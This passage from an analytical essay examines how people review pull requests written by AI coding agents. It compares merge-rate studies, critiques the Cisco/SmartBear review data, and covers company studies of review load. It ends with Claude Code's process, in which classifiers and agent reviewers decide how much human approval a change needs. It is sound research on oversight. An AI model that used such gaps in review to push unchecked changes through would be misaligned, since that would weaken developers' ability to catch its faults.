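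Even for the same agent, the choice of projects and dates changes the answer. Watanabe's team counted every pull request in popular projects up to August 2025, including about 7% that were still open. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted only closed ones, only in projects written in Python, and up to November 2025. The percentages for the second group come from their counts:

| Agent | Merged, according to Watanabe and colleagues | Merged, according to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
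|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% |

Copilot is last in one column and third in the other. Both groups used AIDev to find their projects, so the difference comes mostly from decisions that the headline numbers don't show. Leaving out open pull requests raises the merge rate, and one very active project can shift the figure for an agent with few pull requests.

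Waiting times depend on which pull requests a study includes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. Yet in Watanabe's data, the median Claude Code pull request was merged or closed in under two hours. The results are compatible because the first covers only pull requests that received a human review, while the second also includes those that nobody reviewed. Many quick, unreviewed merges and a few slow reviews would produce both medians.

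In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models with 64 features to 40,214 pull requests. Attributes of the submitter were the strongest predictors of a merge, for both human-written and agent-written pull requests. If experienced maintainers use one agent and newcomers another, comparing the agents will partly mean comparing their users.

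The hardest disagreement to settle is over who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks Copilot for the courier note and then reads the result could be an independent reviewer or an author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no reviewer but their author. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if she counts as independent, and less if she counts as the author. GitHub's approval rule treats her as the author. That seems right for a team that wants two people to see each change, because a developer who forgot the parcel label's 150-character limit when she wrote the issue may well forget it again when she reads the diff.

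Studies also disagree on whether reviewers let more faults through in agents' work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired earlier ones in the same projects. Within 30 days, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a verified fix, and the odds of one were 1.62 times as high as for people's pull requests. When unverified fixes were included, the share was 22.9%. Mazloomzadeh's team traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and found agents' pull requests comparable to people's or slightly less prone to defects. Both methods miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The first also depends on how quickly people repair things, and 70% of the verified fixes to agents' work were made by the same agent that wrote the original pull request. A developer who can ask an agent for a repair in one sentence may fix small faults that she would otherwise have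 left alone.

### Existing code outside the diff

These counts don't show whether a reviewer thought about code that the agent left unchanged. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found a way to observe some of that thinking. In one example, an agent had changed a project's documentation, and a reviewer replied that people more often used another function for the same job. That function already existed in a project file that the agent hadn't touched.

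Farrag's program takes the names in reviewers' line comments and looks them up in the project as it was before the change. He excluded comments by bots and by the pull request's author, and used control comparisons to estimate how many names would match by chance. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects, 6.5% named something that already existed outside the change.

In larger projects, reviewers more often made comments that pointed outside the change. The odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 (interval 1.15 to 1.59) for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. At that rate, if 6.5% of comments pointed outside the change in one project, about 8.6% would in a project with ten times as many code files. Most of the increase was between small projects, with fewer than about 300 code files, and middle-sized ones. The estimates for large projects were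 too imprecise to show a trend.

Comments on people's pull requests followed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no reliable difference specific to agents. The need to know the surrounding code therefore seems to come as much from the project as from who wrote the change. For example, a newcomer and an agent can both write a function that already exists elsewhere in the codebase.

The 6.5% probably understates how often reviewers mention outside code, because the program recognises only names. A reviewer who writes "won't this break the labels?" without naming a file or function may not count. The figure also doesn't measure how often reviewers should have mentioned something and didn't, because a reviewer who checks the label program and finds no problem writes nothing, just like one who has forgotten that the program exists.

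In the courier note example, a careful agent might search the project for other code that uses the order's text and find the label program. If the agent misses that program, an automated reviewer that sees only the pull request will miss it too. A colleague who once fixed the label printer would know to ask about labels, but most of these pull requests get no review from a colleague.

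## What reviewers catch as changes get larger

A colleague who reviews the courier note has only 60 lines to read. Agents also open pull requests of 1,000 lines or more. Reviewers seem likely to miss a larger share of the faults in those, but the best-known evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. It comes from a study that ended in 2006, long before coding agents.

### The Cisco study

For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco Systems reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, the company's audio and video conferencing software, before it entered the shared code. They used SmartBear's review tool, Code Collaborator, and SmartBear analysed the results. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a summary by the people who ran the study, reports a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines.

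The tool recorded how many lines each review contained and how long people spent on it. Reviewers also logged defects there, but SmartBear didn't fully trust those records, so it analysed the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's critical reading of the full chapter, SmartBear defined a defect as any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review. By that definition, a badly named variable counts the same as a bug.

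SmartBear calculated the defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. The average was 32. In 61% of the reviews, reviewers found no defects, and in the others the density ranged from 10 to 130.

| Compared with defect density | What SmartBear found | What it advised |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Below 200 lines, density was "often several times the average" | 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400 |
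| Reading speed | Above 450 lines an hour, density was below average in 87% of cases | 300 to 500 lines an hour at most |
| Length of the session | Reviewers found far fewer defects after about an hour | 60 minutes, and never more than 90 |

AgileConnection's summary wrongly derives the one-hour limit from the other two limits, which are to review at most 400 lines at once and at most 400 lines an hour. At that speed limit, reviewing 400 lines takes at least an hour.

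Other sources support the limit better. *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) discusses "focus fatigue" using research published in 2000 on how efficiently people find defects as a review goes on. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites the same book for the claim that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of reviewing each day, if they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. That is about 300 lines an hour, the slow end of SmartBear's range.

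### Defects found and defects present

SmartBear measured how many defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. That density can fall because reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects or because the code has fewer defects per line. AgileConnection's summary defends density as a measure of effectiveness by imagining two reviewers who read the same code, one of whom finds more defects. The argument works for that case, but the study's chart compares small changes with large ones, which contain different code. If a 1,000-line change is mostly test data or moved files, even a perfect reviewer will find very few defects per line.

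Dividing defects by lines also favours small changes. One defect gives a density of 100 per 1,000 lines in a 10-line change, but only 2 in a 500-line change. Any small change in which the reviewer finds a defect will therefore score high, so a chart of individual reviews will have its highest points among the small changes even if people read everything equally well. The study, as quoted in *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI*, stressed that no review larger than 250 lines produced more than 37 defects per 1,000 lines. That ceiling is probably partly a result of dividing by line count.

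Reading speed is similarly hard to interpret. Slow reading may reveal more defects, but finding and writing up a defect also takes time, so a review that finds nothing will usually look fast.

The timings in SmartBear's Cisco study don't show that people skim large changes, although that is the popular explanation of its result. AgileConnection's summary gives a similar explanation, that a reviewer who doesn't want to spend weeks on a review does a worse job on each file. SmartBear found no clear relationship between the size of a change and the number of lines people read per hour. In the formula used earlier, *t* = *c* × *s*^*b*, that would put *b* at about 1, meaning that time grew in proportion to size. SmartBear also found that the number of defects per hour was roughly steady, with 94% of reviews under 20 an hour whatever their size. If both findings held exactly, defect density would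 be the same for small and large changes. But reading speeds varied widely even between people who reviewed the same code, so the noise could hide a real drop in time per line.

The study is also a vendor's case study of one product at one company, and SmartBear has presented it on its website next to a customer's praise for the tool. It had no control group, since nobody reviewed the same software by another method. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, which is more than three times the advised maximum. Either Cisco's developers regularly ignored the limit or a few very large reviews contained much of the code.

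The numbers still became a rule. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching page, lists a "400-Line Rule" among the "rigid numerical limits" of human comprehension, citing a 2025 analysis of 212,687 pull requests. In that analysis, 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends on how much code arrived in pull requests of that size, so it can't show that reviewers do best there. MacIver (2016), a programmer, accepted a cut-off of about 200 lines but noted that it wasn't clear whether this meant 200 added lines or a 200-line diff.

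Later research suggests that many of the defects found at Cisco weren't bugs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 15% of the changes prompted by reviews affected how the software worked. Most of the rest improved its structure or documentation. If that share applied at Cisco, 32 defects per 1,000 lines would include about five functional ones. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a paper from Microsoft, argued that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change.

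Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the defects that reviewers missed. Shimagaki, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) judged reviewing practices at the phone maker Sony Mobile by the defects that appeared after release. This measure has the same weakness as the revert rate, but it gives reviewers no credit for asking for a better variable name.

### Pull requests of a thousand lines

Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes what happened to review time at the business software company as AI-written changes grew. It reports that code volume rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Pull requests took longer to get through review each quarter, but the time people spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers "were no longer meaningfully engaging with changes".

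If so, *b* was about zero for the largest pull requests, which is the strict version of the claim that oversight weakens in proportion to size. A fall in review time would be worse, since people would be spending less time on a 2,000-line change than on a 1,000-line one. But Salesforce gave no figures for review time and didn't say which pull requests counted as the largest. There are also less worrying explanations, such as a growing share of generated tests and configuration files, which people can check quickly. The post explained why Salesforce had built Prizm, a review system, so the company had a reason to emphasise the problem.

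*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* has figures on the size of changes but none on reviewing. It compares two projects at the software company Lunar Logic that were similar in complexity and team size and shared some engineers. On the first, developers mostly used autocomplete and occasionally asked ChatGPT for help. On the second, Claude wrote all the code.

| Size of pull requests, lines added plus removed | Mostly autocomplete | Written by Claude |
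|---|---|---|
| Average | 232 | 817 |
| Median | 66 | 210 |
| 90th percentile | 600 | 1,799 |
| Share over 500 lines | 13% | 33% |
| Share of tiny changes | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |

At 400 lines an hour, the time needed to read the average pull request rose from about 35 minutes to two hours. Half of Claude's pull requests were still around SmartBear's recommended size or smaller, and most of the extra reading comes from the large ones. Other studies have conflicting results on whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's, and two projects are too few to settle the question.

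The post's subtitle claims that the company now catches fewer bugs, but the post didn't count bugs. It applied the drop found in the Cisco study to the company's new change sizes, so the claim has every weakness of that study. The missing one-line changes also matter less than the post suggests if Claude combined them into larger changes, which somebody still has to read.

### Experiments with planted faults

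Planting faults in the code would avoid the Cisco study's main weakness, because researchers would know how many there were to find. Several recent experiments did this, but mainly to test whether people treat code differently when they believe AI wrote it.

Khojah and colleagues asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files as pull requests. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each, a pace of about 460 lines an hour if they used the full time. People had written all the code before October 2021, except for faults that the researchers added. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and used an eye tracker to record where participants looked. Participants spent longer on a passage when it was labelled, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but scanned it no more thoroughly, judging by how far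 their eyes jumped between fixations.

By design, the study did not measure how many faults people found. It cites earlier work in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, which is some support for using time as a measure of inspection. But the causation could run the other way, since someone who has spotted a bug will keep looking at it.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports another experiment, in which each participant reviewed four snippets containing between zero and four planted bugs. The author's stated seniority biased participants' ratings of the code, but a note that the author had used AI did not. The outcome was again a rating, and the experiment did not deliberately vary snippet size.

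An experiment by Singh and others comes closer to measuring a detection rate. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 385 developers each decided whether to accept one proposed code revision, and some of the revisions were wrong. Labeling the author as human or AI had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. That fits the worry about large changes, which tend to be complex too. But since each developer judged only one revision, the result also means that reviewers can miss errors in a small change if it is hard to follow.

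None of these experiments gave people the same faults in small and large changes and compared how many they caught. A study would need to do that to replace the Cisco chart.

### The same 2,000 lines, three ways

Suppose the shop's agents write 2,000 lines that the developer has to approve. The developer could give 200 approvals of 10 lines each, 10 approvals of 200 lines, or 2 approvals of 1,000 lines. The table uses SmartBear's figure of 400 lines an hour and, in one row, its advice to spend at least five minutes on any review, even of a single line.

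| | 200 approvals | 10 approvals | 2 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in each | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reading time for each | 1.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Total reading time | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Total with a five-minute minimum | 16 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| If she has one hour: time for each | 18 seconds | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| If she has one hour: time per line | 1.8 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

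At 300 lines an hour, the reading would take 6 hours 40 minutes, again regardless of the size of the unit. Careful reading takes 9 seconds a line, but she would have only 1.8. She would be reading 2,000 lines an hour, twice the speed at which, according to AgileConnection's summary, a reviewer can be assumed not to be looking at the code.

The Cisco figures give a rough idea of how many defects the developer would miss. At 32 defects per 1,000 lines, an ordinary review would find 64 in the 2,000 lines. At the 15 defects an hour that SmartBear told teams to expect, she would find 15 in her hour and miss the other 49. If 15% of the missed defects were functional, about seven would affect how the shop works.

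Splitting work into smaller approvals does add time, because each one takes some time to get into. A colleague reading 200 tiny pull requests would have to work out 200 times where she was in the project. This applies much less to inline completions, where the developer is already in the middle of her own plan. At the rough pace estimated earlier for completions, she would check 2,000 lines in about two hours. A colleague reviewing the two large changes would need 2.5 hours for each, which is too long for one sitting, so she would have to stop partway through and resume later. Ten half-hour approvals avoid both problems, but only if she has the five hours.

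Unit size also affects what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. Suppose she has 2,000 lines to review and an hour of careful reading covers 400. If the lines are split into ten equal approvals, she has finished two, and the other eight still show as pending. If they are split into two, she is less than halfway through the first, and approving it would also approve 600 lines she hasn't read.

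### Stacking, size limits and summaries

Developers often handle oversized changes by stacking them, which means splitting the work into a series of pull requests that each build on the one before. As with step-by-step approval in the editor, the reviewer sees only the new lines each time and can object to an early part before reading the rest.

The evidence for stacking is mostly indirect. The Cisco chart supports small units, despite the problems described above, and in Kumar's study of Cursor, people who worked in steps solved more issues. Neither compared reviewing the same change as a stack and as a whole. Stacking does let several colleagues review different parts at once, which adds reviewer hours instead of redistributing the same hours. MacIver read the research as showing that individuals working in parallel do better than a team reviewing together.

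If one person reviews the whole stack, she still has five hours of reading, and she has more decisions to make. Splitting too finely could make her review worse, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session full of prompts. An agent can also split 2,000 finished lines into ten pull requests in minutes, which gives her better stopping points but no more time. If the courier note arrived as a stack, the label program would be missing from every diff, just as it was from the single one.

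A size limit forces the split by rejecting any change over a set number of lines. Reviewers seem to want something like this. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they put more emphasis on bounded change size when judging AI-written pull requests than when judging people's. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* doubts that teams will hold themselves to a limit, because it slows down an agent that can do the whole job at once. Skipping the limit saves time immediately, while missed defects cause problems later.

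A line limit also ignores how hard the lines are to review. Renaming a function across 40 files may exceed the limit although anyone can check it, while a dense 30-line calculation stays under it. Some approval policies instead let small changes merge without human review. If the Cisco result is right, these policies leave people with the changes they review worst.

Guided summaries are meant to help people review a large change without splitting it up. Salesforce's Prizm groups related edits from different files, such as a change to an order form and the code behind it, and marks possible risks by line. Salesforce published no figures on whether reviewers caught more faults with it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, 2026) describes a similar design, developed with the toolmaker JetBrains, in which the reviewer starts with an overview, moves to single files and then to snippets, and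 sees risk ratings for files and lines. The study produced a plan for a tool and didn't test how many faults people find with it.

The Cisco study's evidence on guiding reviewers is ambiguous. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change. Defect density in those reviews never exceeded 30 and was most often zero. SmartBear thought that authors found their own mistakes while writing the notes, but the notes might also have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed at. To decide between these explanations, SmartBear read 300 of the annotated reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code. The blogger who went through the chapter wasn't convinced and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines the author had annotated. If SmartBear is right, the benefit came from authors rethinking their work,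 so notes written by an agent would help only if the agent rechecks its code as it writes them.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) later found the narrowing that the blogger feared, in 72 reviews by 29 developers of programs with planted problems. Some developers worked without help, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and some started from a review that correctly listed every planted problem. Those given a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while the others commented all over the code. ChatGPT's review didn't help developers find more of the serious problems, and even the complete review didn't save them time. Automated reviewers have improved a great deal since 2024, so a current one would probably catch more, but it could still steer people away from whatever it missed.

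In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis describes how people in other fields who work with automated advice also accept more wrong suggestions and notice fewer of the problems that the system failed to flag. If a tool marked the riskiest 400 of 2,000 lines, a developer with one hour would be able to read those at 9 seconds each and skip the rest. That is a better use of the hour than skimming everything, as long as the fault is in those 400 lines.

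## What happened to code review in companies that adopted agents

A reviewer with 2,000 lines to read and one free hour can skim, leave some of the code waiting, or have a colleague read part of it. Companies that adopted agents seem to have done the last two, and their reviewers also sent more code back. The main evidence is a working paper by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton.

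### The Harvard study

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The 4 August version covers 300 million events at 718 companies, including GitHub activity, tasks in the tracking tool Jira and Google Calendar meetings. Three grant programmes paid for the research, and Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to check for confidential information. All the companies are Jellyfish customers, so the sample probably has few teams as small as the online shop's.

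The best-known results come from data that end in March 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a 14 November revision that covers 445 million events at 655 companies, up to August. He thinks the revision supports his view that AI writes code faster than developers can read it.

Comparing each company before and after it adopted agents would be misleading, because other things changed over the same period. Chen and Stratton therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that relies on companies having adopted agents at different times. In a hypothetical example, company A starts using agents in June and company B in December. Between spring and autumn, the average time to merge a pull request rises from 7 days to 10 at A and from 7 to 8 at B. The method attributes B's one-day increase to things that affected both companies, such as summer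 holidays, so the estimated effect of agents is two days. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton dated each company's adoption by combining direct measurements of AI use with its activity on GitHub.

The method assumes that A would have changed as B did if it hadn't adopted agents. That may be wrong if A also reorganised its teams that summer or told everyone to work faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies increasingly require staff to use AI tools. Also, 95% of the companies had agents by the end of the data, so there are few left to compare with in the latest months.

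UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* together report these changes after companies adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | Up 30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | Up 20% |
| Pull requests | Up 23% |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | Up 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48 |
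| Comments per pull request | Up 35% |
| Share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | Up 14% |
| Tasks and large features completed in Jira | No statistically significant change |
| Total employment | No statistically significant change |

These figures cover all pull requests at companies that adopted agents, including those people wrote by hand, so they don't measure how agents' code differs from people's.

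### Reviewers objected more

Chen and Stratton found that pull requests merged more slowly than before, with more comments and more requests for changes. These results suggest that reviewers did not respond to the extra code by approving it without scrutiny. The requests for changes are the strongest evidence, because a reviewer who sends a pull request back has refused it, at least for now.

More refusals don't necessarily mean better inspection because, as with permission prompts, the refusal rate depends on the quality of the proposals and on the reviewers. If the rate doubled, reviewers may have caught twice the share of faults, or twice as much of the code may have been faulty. The rate would also double if four times as much code were faulty and reviewers caught half the share. TechRadar reports that Chen and Stratton think AI-generated code needs substantially more corrections, and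 their economic model lets AI change the quality of code as well as the amount. Nobody planted faults in these pull requests, so the study can't give a detection rate.

The comments are weaker evidence than they look, because AI wrote some of them. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, and AI wrote 23.3% of the comments. If the 35% increase includes those, and AI wrote almost none before, then human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). Some of the human comments were probably also instructions to an agent, as they often were in Duma's data from open-source projects. The requests for changes are stronger evidence, because Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes them as pull requests that a human reviewer returned.

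The increase in waiting time doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Waiting time includes the time authors spend fixing what reviewers objected to, so part of the extra 3.45 days is probably rework. An average can also rise because a few pull requests sit for weeks.

When pull requests wait longer, more of them are open at once. In a steady queue, the average number open equals the number opened each day multiplied by the days each one stays open. A company that opened 100 a day would have had about 700 open at any time before it adopted agents and about 1,290 afterwards, an increase of 83%. Developers have to remember what each one was for when a reviewer asks about it.

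The reading load for each reviewer grew much less. If total staff numbers didn't change and 14% more of them reviewed code, each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests and 14% more lines. This is rough arithmetic from averages that Chen and Stratton estimated separately, but it suggests that companies handled a little under half of the extra lines by having more of their staff review code. Those added reviewers had less time for other work, an effect of agents that the line counts don't measure.

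By the same arithmetic, the average pull request grew by only about 6% (1.30 ÷ 1.23). So the study provides a lot of evidence about how companies respond to a rising volume of code, but very little about how reviewers respond to much larger pull requests.

### Longer queues and skipped reviews

LinearB, which sells tools for managing development work, covered 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organisations in its 2026 benchmark. According to the Finnish outlet ETN, agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In the weaker ones, 37% of agents' pull requests were merged.

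LinearB's finding could explain much of the Harvard result. If 12% of a company's pull requests took five times as long as before and the rest took no longer, the average would rise by about half. Some of the delay in the Harvard data may therefore come from agents' pull requests waiting in a queue, while hand-written ones go through as fast as before. LinearB measured only the wait for a review, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

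In public GitHub projects, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month they studied. One likely reason is that the developer who asked for a change on GitHub can often merge it herself. ETN's account of LinearB's results points to changes with no clear owner, so nobody chases a reviewer. If the shop's agent opens a pull request for the courier note overnight and nobody in particular asked for it, the pull request can stay open for a week even though nobody has rejected it.

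LinearB has a reason to emphasise this problem, because it is launching a platform that gives agents information about code ownership and the risks of a change. In its data, developers who used AI on at least 75% of their coding days merged 96% more pull requests a week than a year earlier, while those who didn't use it merged 3.6% fewer. It is uncertain how much of this difference AI caused, because people who were already speeding up may have been keener to use it.

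Faros AI, another analytics vendor, found signs that reviews were both taking longer and being skipped more often. It used data from 22,000 developers to compare the periods of lowest and highest AI adoption within each organisation. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros had no comparison group like company B, so its figures also reflect anything else that changed between the two periods. If the 31.3% is a count, it could simply reflect a larger number of pull requests.

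But longer reviews and more unreviewed code can go together. Suppose a team used to merge ten pull requests a week with two comments on each. Now it merges twelve, of which three get no comments and the other nine average 3.6 each. The average across all pull requests has risen by 35%, as in the Harvard study, while a quarter of them get no comments. The average doesn't show whether those were spelling corrections or changes to how customers pay, a difference that matters a great deal.

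### Honeycomb's merges and incidents

Honeycomb, which sells software that shows engineers how their systems behave while running, has published both how much more it merged and how often things went wrong. In August 2025 its founders asked all staff to aim to double their productivity within a year. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges to its main codebase on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026.

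According to the post, that number describes the busiest days, usually Wednesdays without meetings, and the calendar average is about half as high. Some of the increase is work that engineers would otherwise have typed themselves. Honeycomb also hired engineers and reorganised its work in the same months. The post calls Honeycomb an outlier and cites a study of about 400 companies by the analytics firm DX, in which AI use rose 65% but pull requests rose only 8%.

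Honeycomb engineers quickly changed how they supervised agents after Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. Between January and March, the number of Claude Code users rose only from 59 to 64, but monthly sessions per person rose from 21 to 70. Honeycomb attributes this to engineers delegating work instead of closely monitoring each step. In April the company added a bot that writes changes from a ticket or a comment, with no person involved until the review. The bot accounted for 3 merges in April, 13 in May and 70 in June, or 8.4% of June's total. Honeycomb had no automatic approval, so human checking increasingly happened at the merge.

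Honeycomb's incidents, meaning faults in the running service, rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Honeycomb estimates that its merges rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. By that estimate, incidents per merge were about 30% below the 2024 level in the first quarter and about 15% above it in the second. Elsewhere in the post, Honeycomb excludes automated bots and puts merges at only about twice their 2025 level, which would make the second-quarter figure look worse. A count of 53 can also vary by about seven in either direction by chance. Honeycomb interprets the figures as showing that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes.

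That is some evidence against a collapse in review. If reviewers had stopped catching anything, incidents would probably have grown much faster than merges. But Honeycomb doesn't report how long reviews took or how often reviewers asked for changes, and other defences, such as switches that turn off a new feature without removing its code, limit the damage. The company had no spectacular failure caused by AI, but it admits that the extra incidents put real strain on its teams, and customers are affected by the number of incidents rather than the rate per merge.

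### Is review really the bottleneck?

Chen and Stratton conclude that review absorbs the time that agents save. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an engineer they interviewed said there is only one bottleneck at a time, and speeding up coding moves it somewhere else. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a GitLab survey of 1,528 people in which 85% said AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, though GitLab sells tools for both of those later stages.

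Others think the real limits are elsewhere. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* names several, including product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes. Release processes matter because many teams release in batches. If the shop updates its website every second Friday, a pull request merged on Tuesday reaches customers on the same day as one merged that Thursday, so a slower review might seem to cause no delay.

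The extra 3.45 days does delay customers, unless the team plans its merges around the release date. If merges are spread evenly over the two-week release cycle, about one change in four (3.45 ÷ 14) misses its Friday release and waits another two weeks. The average delay is still 3.45 days, but it falls entirely on the changes that miss their release.

Batched releases can't explain the flat output in the Harvard study either. Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks in Jira, and many teams mark a task complete when the code merges or passes its tests, before any release. Teams that wait for the release would record tasks up to two weeks late, which hardly matters in data covering several years.

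The same reasoning weakens the review explanation, however. A longer wait delays each feature but doesn't by itself reduce how many a company finishes. If every feature takes three and a half days longer, the shop gets its courier note and the next feature late but still completes the same number each month. Review would reduce output only if pull requests piled up without limit, failed to merge, or needed more work for each finished task.

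Chen and Stratton's data offer some support for that last possibility. Pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of completed tasks did not change significantly, and neither did their size or complexity. So companies apparently needed more pull requests for each task. Some of the additional ones may have repaired earlier ones, and others may have been useful tidying up that nobody had recorded as a task. The data may also have been too noisy to detect a small increase in the number, size or complexity of tasks.

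When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the paper, based on 500 companies, its head of research suggested other explanations. He said that teams might be waiting on decisions about what to build, using AI mainly on low-risk work, or spending the time saved on more testing and more thorough reviews, and that it might be too early to see an effect. Waiting on decisions is the hardest of these to dismiss, because a company that doesn't decide to build more features won't complete more, however quickly it reviews them. But waiting on decisions wouldn't explain why the same companies moved more people into reviewing.

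An O'Reilly article cites CircleCI data on 28 million automated build and test runs. Activity was high on developers' separate branches but flat or declining on the shared code, which places the blockage before the merge, where review and testing happen, and not at the release. The article also reports that Fiona Fung, Claude Code's engineering director at Anthropic, named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks.

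*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied GitHub developers instead of Jellyfish's customers. IT Brew reports the study's finding that, with agents that edit code while the developer works alongside, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. Most of the gain therefore disappeared before anyone opened a pull request for review. Agents write long-winded code, and developers throw much of it away. Review, along with the other steps before a release, could explain only the further drop from 65% to 20%.

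Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that they mostly have to work together. In the formula that economists usually use, with both counting equally, output is

*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by about 21%. Making *A* as large as you like raises it by no more than 26%, unless people also put in more work or become more productive. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any positive weight on human effort produces a ceiling of this kind. Reviewing is one part of *H*, and so is deciding what to build.

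Chen and Stratton recommend that companies invest in review capacity as well as in writing more code. They also think the review bottleneck could shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less manual checking, though Infobae notes that their data don't yet show this. The only quick way for a company to relieve its reviewers is to require their approval for less code, since improving the code or adding reviewers takes longer.

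## Claude Code's own repository: approving rules instead of changes

The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code has reduced its reviewers' workload by requiring their approval for fewer changes. Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang described this approach on 15 October 2026, when Claude was writing about 90% of the team's code. According to Wang, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

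That one person may have had little to do with the code beyond typing a request into a chat. In July, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reported that Claude Tag, which takes requests in the chat program Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

### The path of a change

If the shop copied this process for the courier note, then before there was a pull request, Claude would run the tests and the build, and a second agent that hadn't seen the conversation behind the diff would read it. The developer could also ask for evidence, such as a screenshot of the notes box to compare with the design.

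Once the pull request is open, any CI failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. According to @IT, a Japanese technology site that summarised the post, a finding becomes a comment only if enough agents agree. The agents read the diff against the whole project and the stated purpose of the change, so they could find the label program's 150-character limit. A separate automated review looks for security problems, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

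A classifier also reads the change and rates its risk, which determines how many people must approve it:

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, once the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and the model's standing instructions | One |
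| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can send a change to a person for review even when the rating doesn't require it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who studied the process and blogs as paddo, adds that changes to billing, the auto-updater and the CI files always need a person's approval, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

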